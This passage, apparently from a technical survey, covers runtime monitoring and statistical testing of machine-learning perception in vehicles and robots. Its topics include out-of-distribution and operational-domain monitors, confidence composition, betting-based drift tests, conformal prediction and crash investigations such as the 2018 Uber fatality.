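They also point out that errors cluster in time. Engineers train a network on shuffled images from many trips, but a single trip usually has one kind of weather. Suppose the lane-keeping network is wrong on 1% of images. If the errors were independent, the chance that any given ten consecutive images would all be wrong is $0.01^{10}$, or 1 in $10^{20}$. But if the errors all come from one patch of fog, an hour's drive could have 36 seconds of continuous errors. A monitor therefore needs to distinguish an isolated bad estimate, which the controller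 can tolerate, from the start of a long run of errors.

A robot can also act to stay within conditions it can handle. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data. Their paper sets out research questions and has no experiments, so it does not show how well this would work.

### Three monitors for a landing aid

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three classes of monitor on a network that finds the runway in a camera image. They implemented one example of each:

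- The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted approach. The design assumes that satellite navigation and motion sensors supply these data.
- The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected images with values that were extreme compared with the training images.
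- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looked at values inside the network. It recorded the ranges these values took when the network was right in training, and rejected outputs that fell outside them.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. Dario and colleagues used three measures: *safety gain*, the share of all images on which the monitor rejected a wrong output; *residual hazard*, the share on which it accepted a wrong output; and *availability cost*, the share on which it rejected a correct one. The table gives these per 1,000 images. Its last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among accepted images.

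| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors nearly halved the residual hazard, but they rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. Rejecting 408 at random would have removed about 82 of the 202 errors. The ODD and OOD monitors barely beat random rejection, while 38% of the outputs that the OMS monitor rejected were wrong. Dario and colleagues argue that the classes of monitor complement each other because their safety gains nearly add up. This is weak evidence, because monitors that rejected images at random would also catch mostly different errors.

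The OOD monitor rejected images more often when Dario and colleagues altered them with blur, noise, brightness changes or artificial fog. It caught every error under medium and heavy defocus blur, but only because it rejected every image. It rejected 947 of 1,000 images in the heaviest fog, although the network was right on 707. With medium frosted blur, it caught 60 of 386 errors, fewer than the 75 that random rejection at the same rate would have caught. Dario and colleagues accept frequent rejections in such conditions because the conditions are rare, but they conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

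The written ODD required clear daylight without fog, but the data set contained no weather data, so the ODD monitor checked only position and attitude. A monitor named after an assumption can therefore check only part of that assumption.

### From a contract to a monitor

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, studied this gap in ordinary software. An *assume-guarantee contract* has the form $A \Rightarrow G$: if the environment satisfies assumption $A$, the component provides guarantee $G$. Engineers can prove the implication before release, but can check $A$ only once the environment is known. Adding a monitor extends the specification to

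$$(A \Rightarrow G) \land (\neg A \Rightarrow \text{Alarm}),$$

where $\neg A$ means that the assumption is false.

The example is a program that adds up the distance travelled from GPS readings. Each line of input should contain a time, a latitude and a longitude, and times must never decrease. The monitor runs inside the program and observes the numbers only after a standard library has read them. It therefore checks an *internal assumption* about the library's output, which can differ from the contract's assumption about the input.

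One version of the program reads one number at a time and ignores line breaks. If a new sensor adds altitude to each line, this version reads an altitude of 35 metres as the next time, and the monitor raises an alarm because 35 is earlier than the previous time, say 100. A second version reads one line at a time and harmlessly ignores the altitude. But if a sensor stops sending line breaks, this version treats the whole journey as one line, uses only the first point and computes the wrong distance, and the monitor raises no alarm.

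The monitor therefore needs verifying as well as the program. Sokolsky and colleagues check that every input permitted by the contract also passes the monitor, which rules out alarms while the assumption holds. This check does not rule out missed violations, such as the program without line breaks. They suggest adding the number of points at the end of the file so that the monitor could detect missing points.

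The lane-keeping car could have the same problem. Suppose its camera software repeats the last image whenever a new one fails to arrive. A monitor that checks paint contrast would accept every image while the car steered by an old one. Comparing the camera's time stamps with a separate clock would reveal the fault.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Often a monitor can only estimate the probability that an assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such estimates into confidence in the guarantee:

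1. Prove the system safe under explicit assumptions, and write down which combination of them is sufficient.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recordings where the truth is known. A monitor is calibrated if, among all the moments when it outputs 0.9, the assumption holds in 90%.
3. Combine the outputs with a rule that fits the logic. If safety needs both $A_1$ and $A_2$, the simplest rule is the product, $M = M_1 M_2$.

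If the lane-keeping car's monitors output 0.95 for the error bound and 0.9 for tyre grip, the combined confidence is 0.855.

The product rule requires the monitors' calibration errors to have known limits. The assumptions must be independent given the combined figure, and that figure must add no information about any assumption beyond what the assumption's own monitor provides. The result tracks safety closely only if the model also covers most safe behaviour and a broken assumption usually leads to failure. Harmless glare on a straight road violates this last condition and would make the combined confidence too low.

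If the combined output is $x$ and the two calibration errors are at most $e_1$ and $e_2$, both smaller than $x$, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least

$$(x-e_1)(x-e_2).$$

For an output of 0.9 and calibration errors of 0.05, this is only 0.72. Even with perfect calibration it is 0.81, because a product of 0.9 implies only that each factor is at least 0.9.

Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. Whether that is right depends on how the assumptions combine. Suppose each of two assumptions holds 90% of the time. If the car needs both to hold, independence gives 81%. If one cause always breaks both together, the true figure is 90%, so assuming independence is still conservative. If the car needs only one of two cameras to work, independence gives 99%, but the true figure with a shared cause is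 again 90%, so a shared cause is most dangerous when one component serves as a backup for another.

The team tested the method on two simulated systems. In one, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and it could fail if the hill was steeper than in the verified model or if the starting position and sensor noise combined badly. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would stick. The table shows how well each method separated safe from unsafe outcomes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

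| Method | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the starting or current state | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Monitor of the model | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Every combination beat both single monitors. The last two methods need recordings in which both monitors ran together. The product method does not, so separate teams can build its monitors. However, in its worst range of outputs, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems. Recalibrating with a heavier penalty for overconfidence fixed this for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. The assumptions were unusually close to necessary, since the systems stayed safe in only 18% and 6% of cases where an assumption failed.

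*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) objects to merging proofs, statistics and field observations into a single confidence score, because they are different kinds of evidence. A combined score also hides the source of the doubt, which engineers need to know to choose a remedy. With a confidence of 0.7, they would need new paint if the doubt is about contrast, but new tyres if it is about grip. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes linking assumption monitors and confidence monitors to the safety case, which would let engineers trace an alarm to the claim it undermines.

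### Temporal conditions on image representations

Monitors can check conditions over time, such as "the gripper holds the object until it reaches the box". Someone normally has to build a detector for "holds" first. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid this by using an encoder, a trained network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Similar scenes usually have embeddings that are close together. The engineer supplies reference images of the concept, and the basic condition is

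$$\min_g d(z_t, z_g) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $z_t$ is the embedding of the current image, $z_g$ that of a reference image, $d$ a distance and $\varepsilon$ a threshold. Operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" then combine these conditions.

In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four images the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The condition "always not grasped" fails at the fourth image, in which the robot has grasped the object.

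One way to set the threshold is to use recordings in which the truth is known. For each recording, the program finds the largest distance at which the concept was present. With 40 recordings and an accepted failure rate of 10%, it sets the threshold to the 37th smallest of these distances. The monitor then has at least a 90% chance of recognising every true instance in a new recording made under the same conditions. This guarantee does not limit false detections, so a very large threshold would also satisfy it.

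In a simulated navigation task, the monitor with this threshold detected 93% of the frames in which a vehicle had reached its goal, and 79% of its detections were correct. It was correct in 98.5% of all frames, but the vehicle was at the goal in only about 5%, so a monitor that never reported arrival would have been correct in about 95%. On five recordings of real robot arms, with thresholds chosen to balance missed and false detections, the method's average F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.81. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, scored 0.39, but this is weak evidence of what current models could do.

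A distance between embeddings depends on the image and the encoder, and it provides information about the world only if it tracks a state of the world. Kapoor and colleagues make this requirement precise by calling a monitor *semantically correct* if it always gives the same verdict as a monitor with access to the true state. Experiments can support a claim of semantic correctness for the conditions they cover, but the monitor's formula cannot establish it.

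Suppose the lane-keeping car's condition is "the image is always at least 0.4 away from reference images of unmarked roads". If the maker installs a new encoder, the same image may be at a different distance from the references, even though no road has changed. The identical images of shallow and deep water on the wet road would also have identical embeddings, so no threshold could separate them. The true state needs a careful definition too. In the robot-arm recordings, "holding" meant that the gripper was more than half closed, which could be true even if it had closed on nothing.

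*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conditions in terms of physical quantities, such as clearance, which a network estimates from images. A calibration step subtracts a margin from the estimate so that the true value is above the result with 90% probability. An engineer can check such a condition with a measuring instrument, whatever encoder the car uses.

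With this approach, a monitor can fail to confirm a condition that is true. At a simulated crossroads, the way ahead had stayed clear over the last 16 steps in nearly all cases, but one version of the monitor could confirm this in 87% of cases and another in 60%. When Hoxha and colleagues required the guarantee to hold at every moment of an episode, both figures dropped to about 36%.

A monitor can also meet a 90% guarantee while often missing unsafe moments, because the guarantee averages over safe and unsafe ones. In data from Waymo vehicles, one safety condition was false about 4% of the time. One version of the monitor wrongly confirmed the condition in 32% of those cases and the other in 10%, yet both met the guarantee. The images were overhead drawings made from recorded traffic, so the test did not cover glare or a dirty lens.

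### Warning time

A correct alarm helps only if enough time remains to act. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at $a$ after a delay $\tau$ travels

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. At 30 metres per second with braking at 6 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 75 metres, and each second of delay adds 30. With a delay of two seconds, the car needs 135 metres.

The lane-keeping network looks 40 metres ahead. If its monitor detects the end of the paint at that distance, the car will still pass it at about 20 metres per second, even if it brakes instantly. To stop within those 40 metres with a half-second delay before braking, the car could travel at no more than 19 metres per second, or 69 km/h. At the car's original speed, a map warning 150 metres ahead would leave 2.5 seconds before braking had to begin. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording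 such a deadline and the signal's update rate for every monitored condition, along with items already in Leveson's entries, such as the response and who is responsible.

In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) tested a monitor on a simulated delivery robot. They had verified that the robot would stop in time if no obstacle moved faster than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor checked for faster obstacles and made the robot brake when it detected one. The robot still collided with obstacles that moved much faster than the limit, even when it reacted from far away. When it reacted only at close range, it also collided, in some cases with obstacles that stayed within the limit. Reacting from farther away reduced the number of collisions.

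The assumption that obstacles move no faster than 0.2 metres per second is hard to monitor because it fails without warning. The robot can detect a violation only when an obstacle is already exceeding that speed. For conditions that worsen gradually, such as fog, designers can set a second threshold at which the car slows down before the assumption fails.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but leaves less time to respond. Suppose a monitor checks 20 images a second and wrongly flags one in 1,000. It would raise 72 false alarms an hour. If the assumption really fails once in 100 hours, there would be 7,200 false alarms for each true one, and a driver would soon ignore them all.

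Requiring three flagged images in a row delays the alarm by a tenth of a second, in which time the vehicle travels three metres. If the errors were independent, there would be about one false alarm in 14,000 hours. But a billboard or a long shadow can cause false flags in many successive images, so engineers have to measure how false alarms cluster before they choose how many flagged images to require. A false alarm can also cause harm directly if it triggers hard braking in traffic.

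### Shared causes and fallbacks

The billboard and the shadow affect the monitor because it uses the camera. Using the same camera for perception and monitoring can also make both fail together. Suppose the lane-keeping network makes a dangerous error on one drive in 1,000 and the monitor misses one error in 100. If the misses are independent of what caused the errors, an undetected error occurs on one drive in 100,000. If the usual cause of the errors is a reflection that looks like paint, and such a reflection always makes both the network and the monitor fail, the rate is close to one in 1,000.

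A monitor that uses the same camera as the system it checks can still detect problems that are visible in the image, such as a lens whited out by the sun. Tesla's visibility monitor also relies on the cameras it checks. Even a separate sensor can miss a problem. The landing aid's position data were independent of its camera but could not reveal fog, and a rain sensor on the car cannot detect worn paint. Two monitors with different sensors may also share a computer or power supply. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends testing safeguards both individually and together.

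The response to an alarm also depends on assumptions. Braking at 6 metres per second squared requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.61 between tyre and road. If the maker has assumed only 0.5, it can count on braking at only about 4.9, and the stopping distance without delay grows from 75 to 92 metres. The rain that triggers the alarm may reduce friction further. Handing control to the driver is safe only if the driver is watching the road, and even a driver who responds in four seconds travels 120 metres before doing so. Stopping in the lane is safe only if the cars behind can stop as well.

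Sinha and colleagues make the same point about the drone, which should not respond to a perception failure by landing on a busy road. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot carrying a mug, which it can put down only if a suitable surface is within reach. After putting the mug down, the robot must check whether the area is clear and the mug is stable before it continues.

The lane-keeping car therefore needs to monitor the conditions for each fallback before anything goes wrong. If a camera inside the car detects that the driver has looked away, the car can no longer hand over control immediately. It could then slow down or increase its following distance while it can still see the lane markings well.

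## Statistical tests on data from deployment

A monitor in the car checks one moment at a time, but many assumptions are about how often something happens, and engineers can check these only by counting over many drives. Suppose the maker of the lane-keeping car assumes that the offset error exceeds 0.5 metres in at most 1% of checked frames, which are camera images whose correct offset somebody has worked out afterwards.

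### Comparing old and new inputs

Engineers often start by comparing unlabelled images. A two-sample test compares a sample of old images with a sample of new ones and calculates how probable their differences would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single measurement, such as brightness. For every brightness level, it computes the share of each sample at or below that level, then finds the largest gap between the two shares.

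Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of applying such tests to images. An image has too many pixels to test well, so they first reduced each image to a few numbers. They tested each number separately and divided the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. The best reduction overall was the set of probabilities that an image classifier gave to the classes. With this reduction, the tests detected 47% of artificial shifts using 100 new images and 79% using 10,000. But they detected weak noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

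Some of the differences they detected were harmless. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. The statistical test detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test also detected a difference between the standard training and test images of the MNIST handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly to the right, which did not harm accuracy either.

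Sample size affects both kinds of mistake. With $n$ frames in each sample and a 5% false-alarm rate, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.061 for 1,000 frames. If new roadworks cause the lane-keeping network to make errors in 3% of frames and nothing else changes, no share can move by more than 0.03, so the test will probably miss an error rate three times the permitted one. For a million frames the threshold is only 0.0019, and a slightly brighter summer can set off the test even if the network works as well as before.

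Reducing the images to a few numbers can also hide a shift, because many different images produce the same numbers. No comparison of images can reveal a change like the deep water on the wet road. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggested labelling the new images that look least like the old ones. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images.

### A betting test on the error rate

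Engineers can test the 1% assumption directly on checked frames, but they will want to repeat the test. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on new frames every night, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 nights. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm on an endless stream of data. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a test repeated on a moving window raised false alarms on 67% of unchanged streams from one data set and 75% from another.

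A test based on betting avoids this problem, and engineers can read it after every frame. It works like a gambler who bets that the assumption is false:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. If the offset error in a checked frame exceeds 0.5 metres, multiply the wealth by 10.9. Otherwise, multiply it by 0.9.
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

If the probability of a violation is $p$, each frame multiplies the wealth on average by

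$$10.9p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 + 10p.$$

This is exactly 1 when $p$ is 1%, and less than 1 when $p$ is smaller. The expected wealth therefore never rises above 1 as long as the assumption holds. Let $q$ be the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20, and suppose the gambler stops betting when it does. The cases that end in an alarm contribute at least $20q$ to the expected wealth, which is at most 1. So $q$ is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the test runs. This result is called Ville's inequality.

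If the true rate is 5%, the wealth tends to grow. Since the test multiplies, it is easiest to add up logarithms. The average change per frame is

$$0.05 \ln 10.9 + 0.95 \ln 0.9 \approx 0.0193,$$

and the wealth has to grow by $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$. At this speed it reaches 20 after roughly 155 frames. The mean delay is closer to 200, because the wealth jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. Individual delays vary widely. Two violations in the first 18 frames are enough for an alarm, which happens 23% of the time at this rate.

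The choice of multipliers determines which violations the test can detect. With 10.9 and 0.9, the wealth tends to shrink unless the true rate is above about 4.2%, so a rate of 3% breaks the assumption but may never cause an alarm. Multipliers of 5 and 0.9595, which are also fair at 1%, lower this break-even rate to 2.5% and shorten the calculated delay at a rate of 5% from 155 frames to 73. Engineers who do not know what rate to expect can divide the starting wealth among several pairs of multipliers, because a sum of fair bets is still fair.

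### Runs of similar frames

The 5% limit requires that, for every frame, the probability of a violation given everything that happened before is at most 1%. A long-run average of 1% is not enough. Video often fails to meet this per-frame condition because errors cluster in time.

Suppose that glare always spoils ten checked frames in a row and has a one-in-1,000 chance of beginning at each normal frame. Just under 1% of all frames are then violations. But ten violations in a row multiply the wealth by about 24 billion, so glare that begins within the first 199 frames always causes an alarm. The overall chance of an alarm is about 20% instead of 5%. Such an alarm correctly shows that the error rate can far exceed 1% for short periods, but not that the yearly average is above 1%.

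*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in programs that forecast 96 steps ahead. Successive forecasts share 95 of the 96 values each is scored against, so their errors are closely related. In a simulation where nothing harmful had changed, a betting test with a 5% limit on false alarms raised alarms in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no values, and in 58 or 59 when they did. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee, as long as the error-scoring method stayed fixed.

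The car's engineers could similarly check one frame per drive. They could also wait until the end of the month and draw frames at random from the complete recordings, putting each frame back after drawing it. This makes the premise hold, because every draw has the same chance of a violation regardless of earlier draws. But the result describes only that month's average, and it arrives too late to warn drivers during the month.

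For other purposes, the test should detect a run of bad frames. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, use the same kind of bet on programs that follow an object through a video. They test the assumption that the expected tracking quality, given the past, stays above a minimum. This assumption is false when the program has lost the object, so the bets should then win in quick succession. The authors also adjust the size of the bets to recent frames, and the test remains valid as long as each bet is fixed before the next result.

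### Changes after a long safe period

The test loses wealth while the rate is low, so it takes longer to respond if the rate later rises. After 1,000 frames at a rate of exactly 1%, the wealth in the lane-keeping test has typically fallen to about $10^{-35}$. If the rate then rises to 5%, the wealth needs about 4,300 frames to reach 20.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by holding back part of the starting wealth for later bets. If a thousandth of the starting wealth goes into a new series of bets just after the change, that share has to grow by a factor of 20,000, which takes about 510 frames instead of 4,300. Since nobody knows when the change will come, the method starts a new series at every step, each with a small share of the wealth.

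In their main image experiment, 8,000 ordinary photographs were followed by corrupted ones. Their method detected the change after a median of 51 images, against 245 for an earlier betting test. They also prove that any test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must have some extra delay for late changes, and that this delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Their test used only scores computed from the images, so an alarm shows that the inputs changed, but not whether the classifier got worse.

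### Conformal prediction

The maker set the limit of 0.5 metres. *Conformal prediction* derives such a limit from data, much as Kapoor and colleagues set one of their thresholds. Suppose engineers have 99 checked frames. They take the 90th smallest error, say 0.3 metres, and report the network's estimate for the next frame as plus or minus 0.3 metres.

This range contains the true offset with at least 90% probability if the 100 frames are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. The newest error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. Frames from one drive are not exchangeable if it gets dark during the drive.

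The 90% is also only an average. If 10% of the frames were taken at night, the range could contain the true offset in 94% of day frames but only 54% of night frames. If the share of night frames then rises to 30%, the overall rate drops to 82%.

Reweighting can correct for this covariate shift. Night frames have become three times as common, so each old night frame counts three times, and each old day frame counts 0.78 times. The engineers then widen the range until the errors outside it carry at most 10% of the total weight. This works only if the weights are right, the errors by day and by night are distributed as before, and the old data include every kind of frame that now occurs. If the old data contain no snow, for example, reweighting them provides no evidence about errors in snow.

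*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) states that engineers cannot verify that the shift is purely a covariate shift or that the weights are accurate, but it offers a partial check. Engineers label a few new frames and compare the network's errors on them with the reweighted old errors. A clear difference shows that at least one of the two premises is false, but agreement does not prove either premise true. For example, a network that used to err to the left and now errs equally far to the right still has errors of the same size.

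### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A test on a model's errors is unaffected by changes in the images that don't affect those errors. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) develops a general method for testing errors. The method computes an upper limit on the average error under the original conditions. After each new labelled example, it computes a lower limit on the average error since release, using a formula that stays valid however often the results are checked. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than an agreed tolerance. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs labels, which may arrive late.

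They tested it on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the three distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it probably looks the mildest to a person. In another test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently did more harm than they would tolerate.

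However, the average since release responds slowly to changes in the violation rate. If 1% of the lane-keeping network's first 100,000 checked frames have violations and the rate then jumps to 5%, the average takes more than 33,000 further frames to pass 2%.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, bet on the ranks that conformal prediction uses. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally probable and no bet wins on average. If large errors keep arriving, the wealth grows. A separate test looks only at the inputs, and when it detects a shift, WATCH begins to reweight the old data. The results of the two tests together suggest a cause:

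| Test on inputs | Test on errors | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A covariate shift that reweighting can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | A covariate shift too severe for reweighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | A concept shift |

Roadworks change both images and answers. WATCH would probably attribute the resulting errors to a severe covariate shift, so its diagnosis is a starting point for an investigation.

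In experiments on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductor data, WATCH detected harmful concept shifts after an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled examples. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537, 603 and 803 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. Under a harmless covariate shift in the medical data, betting without reweighting caused unnecessary alarms, which WATCH avoided by adapting to the shift.

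Prinster and colleagues have since corrected the theory. The original theorem omitted the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order, and they found a counterexample with three observations. The omission does not affect their own experiments, but consecutive video frames violate the condition because each frame resembles the one just before it.

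A later comparison, *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), was less favourable to WATCH. Oda's reimplementation of it, run on artificial data streams, detected strong concept shifts within 34 to 51 examples, but missed three of five weaker ones and raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams. Oda's own method trains one classifier to tell old data from new using only the inputs, and a second that also receives the correct answers. If the second classifier does better, the relation between inputs and answers has changed. This method missed no shifts and raised no false alarms in 40 runs, but it took 500 to 1,650 examples to detect a shift. Forty clean runs are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and Oda designed both the method and the test.

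Oda's method also gives a separate result when old and new inputs hardly overlap. Nobody can then tell from the data whether the correct answers have changed, so the advice is to collect more data. Distinguishing between kinds of shift can save money. On a stream with a harmless covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

Engineers can also agree in advance on how much change is acceptable. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) tests whether the inputs have moved outside the agreed limits. The car's maker might accept any share of night frames between 5% and 30%, if checked frames show that the error rate stays within 1% throughout that range. The maker must set the range before looking at the new data, since otherwise it could choose a range to fit the data.

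### Where the correct answers come from

Most of these tests need correct offsets, and each way of getting them has its own weaknesses.

The cheapest way to check a perception estimate is to compare it with later sensor views. A lane line that is faint at 40 metres is clearer at 10, so a program with the whole recording can often correct an earlier estimate. This doesn't work where the paint has worn away completely, because the later views come from the same camera.

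People can mark the lines by hand. They recognise a tar-filled crack that would fool the network, but they cannot see through fog, and converting their marks into metres requires an accurate description of the camera's mounting. Their standards may also change over time. *Who Drifted* examines this problem where one language model grades another. It uses a separate stream of reference items to distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the system being graded. The car's maker could similarly mix frames with known offsets into the labellers' work. If the labellers' answers on those frames begin to change, a rising error rate may be due more to the labellers than to the network.

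Surveyed positions come from precise satellite positioning and a detailed map. They do not depend on the camera, but they cover only mapped roads, and the map can become wrong when a road crew repaints the lines. If the surveyed offset can be wrong by 0.1 metres, a measured error of 0.55 metres may be only 0.45, which is within a limit of 0.5. An engineer should therefore count only measured errors above 0.6 metres to be sure that each is a violation, or all those above 0.4 metres to be sure of catching every violation.

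All three sources take time. When Oda delivered the labels 1,000 examples late, detection of concept shifts came 2,300 examples after the change instead of 1,300. With labels 2,000 examples late, it came 3,300 examples after the change.

### Which frames the car saves

Cars record far more video than their makers can store, so the cars save only selected moments, such as hard braking or a sudden correction by the driver. The automated-driving monitors in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), for example, trigger a recording when perception models disagree or a scene looks unfamiliar. Selecting recordings this way is sensible for collecting training data, but it makes them a poor basis for estimating an error rate.

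Suppose a million frames contain 5,000 violations, a rate of 0.5%, and the triggers save 20,000 frames, including 2,000 of the violations. The rate among the saved frames is 10%, so the betting test would almost certainly raise an alarm even though the assumption holds. Dividing the 2,000 saved violations by the full million frames gives 0.2%, which is too low because it leaves out the other 3,000 violations. Neither the driver nor any monitor responded to those errors, and they may be the most dangerous.

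The remedy is to save some of the other frames at random. If the car keeps one in 100 of the remaining 980,000, the sample will contain about 30 violations, each of which stands for 100. The estimate is then

$$\frac{2{,}000 + 30 \times 100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%.$$

Chance alone could put this estimate anywhere between about 0.4% and 0.6%. For the betting test, it is simpler to draw a separate random sample from all frames, including those the triggers saved.

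A random sample can become biased if some of its data are missing. Cars in remote valleys may never upload their recordings, and labellers may skip frames in which they cannot find the lane. If 2% of the sampled frames have no label, the true violation rate could be up to two percentage points higher than the rate among labelled frames, so the assumption that the rate is at most 1% remains unproven. A cautious audit would count every unlabelled frame as a violation, or send somebody to survey the stretches of road where those frames were recorded.

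### Estimating accuracy with few labels or none

A second program can supply provisional answers for frames that nobody has checked. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these provisional answers with a few correct ones. Suppose the second program reports violations in 3% of 15,000 unchecked frames. On 1,000 checked frames it reports 2.5%, while the true figure is 4%. It therefore underestimates the rate by 1.5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the unchecked frames is 4.5%. As long as the checked frames come from the same conditions as the unchecked ones, the correction works even if the second program is bad, though the estimate is then less precise.

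In one of their experiments, noise in the images gradually increased, and the classifier's average error passed the agreed limit at step 600. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, their method raised an alarm at about step 760. With only the labelled images, it raised one at about step 800, and a method that used no labels raised none during the experiment. The unlabelled images thus shortened the delay by about a fifth, but they do not replace the labels. The accepted chance of a false alarm in the experiment was 25%, which is high for a safety audit.

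*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) goes further and replaces all the true errors with estimated ones. It calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in the estimates, and controlled false alarms well in experiments. But Zhang and colleagues object that such methods depend on assumptions that are hard to validate. For example, a program that predicts the lane-keeping network's errors from paint contrast will work only while low contrast remains the main cause of errors. If a new road surface full of tar-filled cracks caused large errors at high contrast, the estimated error rate would stay low. Estimating errors from the network's own confidence has the same weakness. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues note that a tracking program's confidence can stay high after the program has drifted to the wrong object.

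A monitor that scores well in testing may have learned only to recognise the conditions in which failures are common. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined monitors that predict when a driving system's planned direction will be wrong. The monitors separated failures from successes well overall, but the driving command alone, such as "turn left", also did so, scoring 0.795 where 0.5 is guessing. Failures were common in turns and rare on straight roads, and the monitors had largely learned to recognise turns. Among sharply curved paths, their predictions were close to guessing. An estimate of the driving system's accuracy based on such a monitor would fall in a month with more turns, even if the system had become better at turning.

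## Investigations and recalls of vehicles on public roads

Car makers rarely publish the labelled frames that such tests need. When an assumption fails on a public road, outsiders usually learn about it from crash investigations, recall reports and regulators' letters. Each of these is worth checking for what the maker assumed, whether anyone had written the assumption down, whether the car or the company detected the violation, and what happened next.

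In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and there was none where Herzberg was crossing. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the object's earlier positions at each switch, so it never correctly predicted Herzberg's path. In effect, the design assumed that people cross only at crosswalks. Reviewers would have rejected that assumption if it had been written down. The remaining safeguard was a safety driver, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB's 2019 report gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's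 inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

### Tesla's cameras and their monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed on ordinary streets while the driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a runtime monitor, the "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the camera images are no longer good enough and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports both changes. It is the closing summary of a first investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States.

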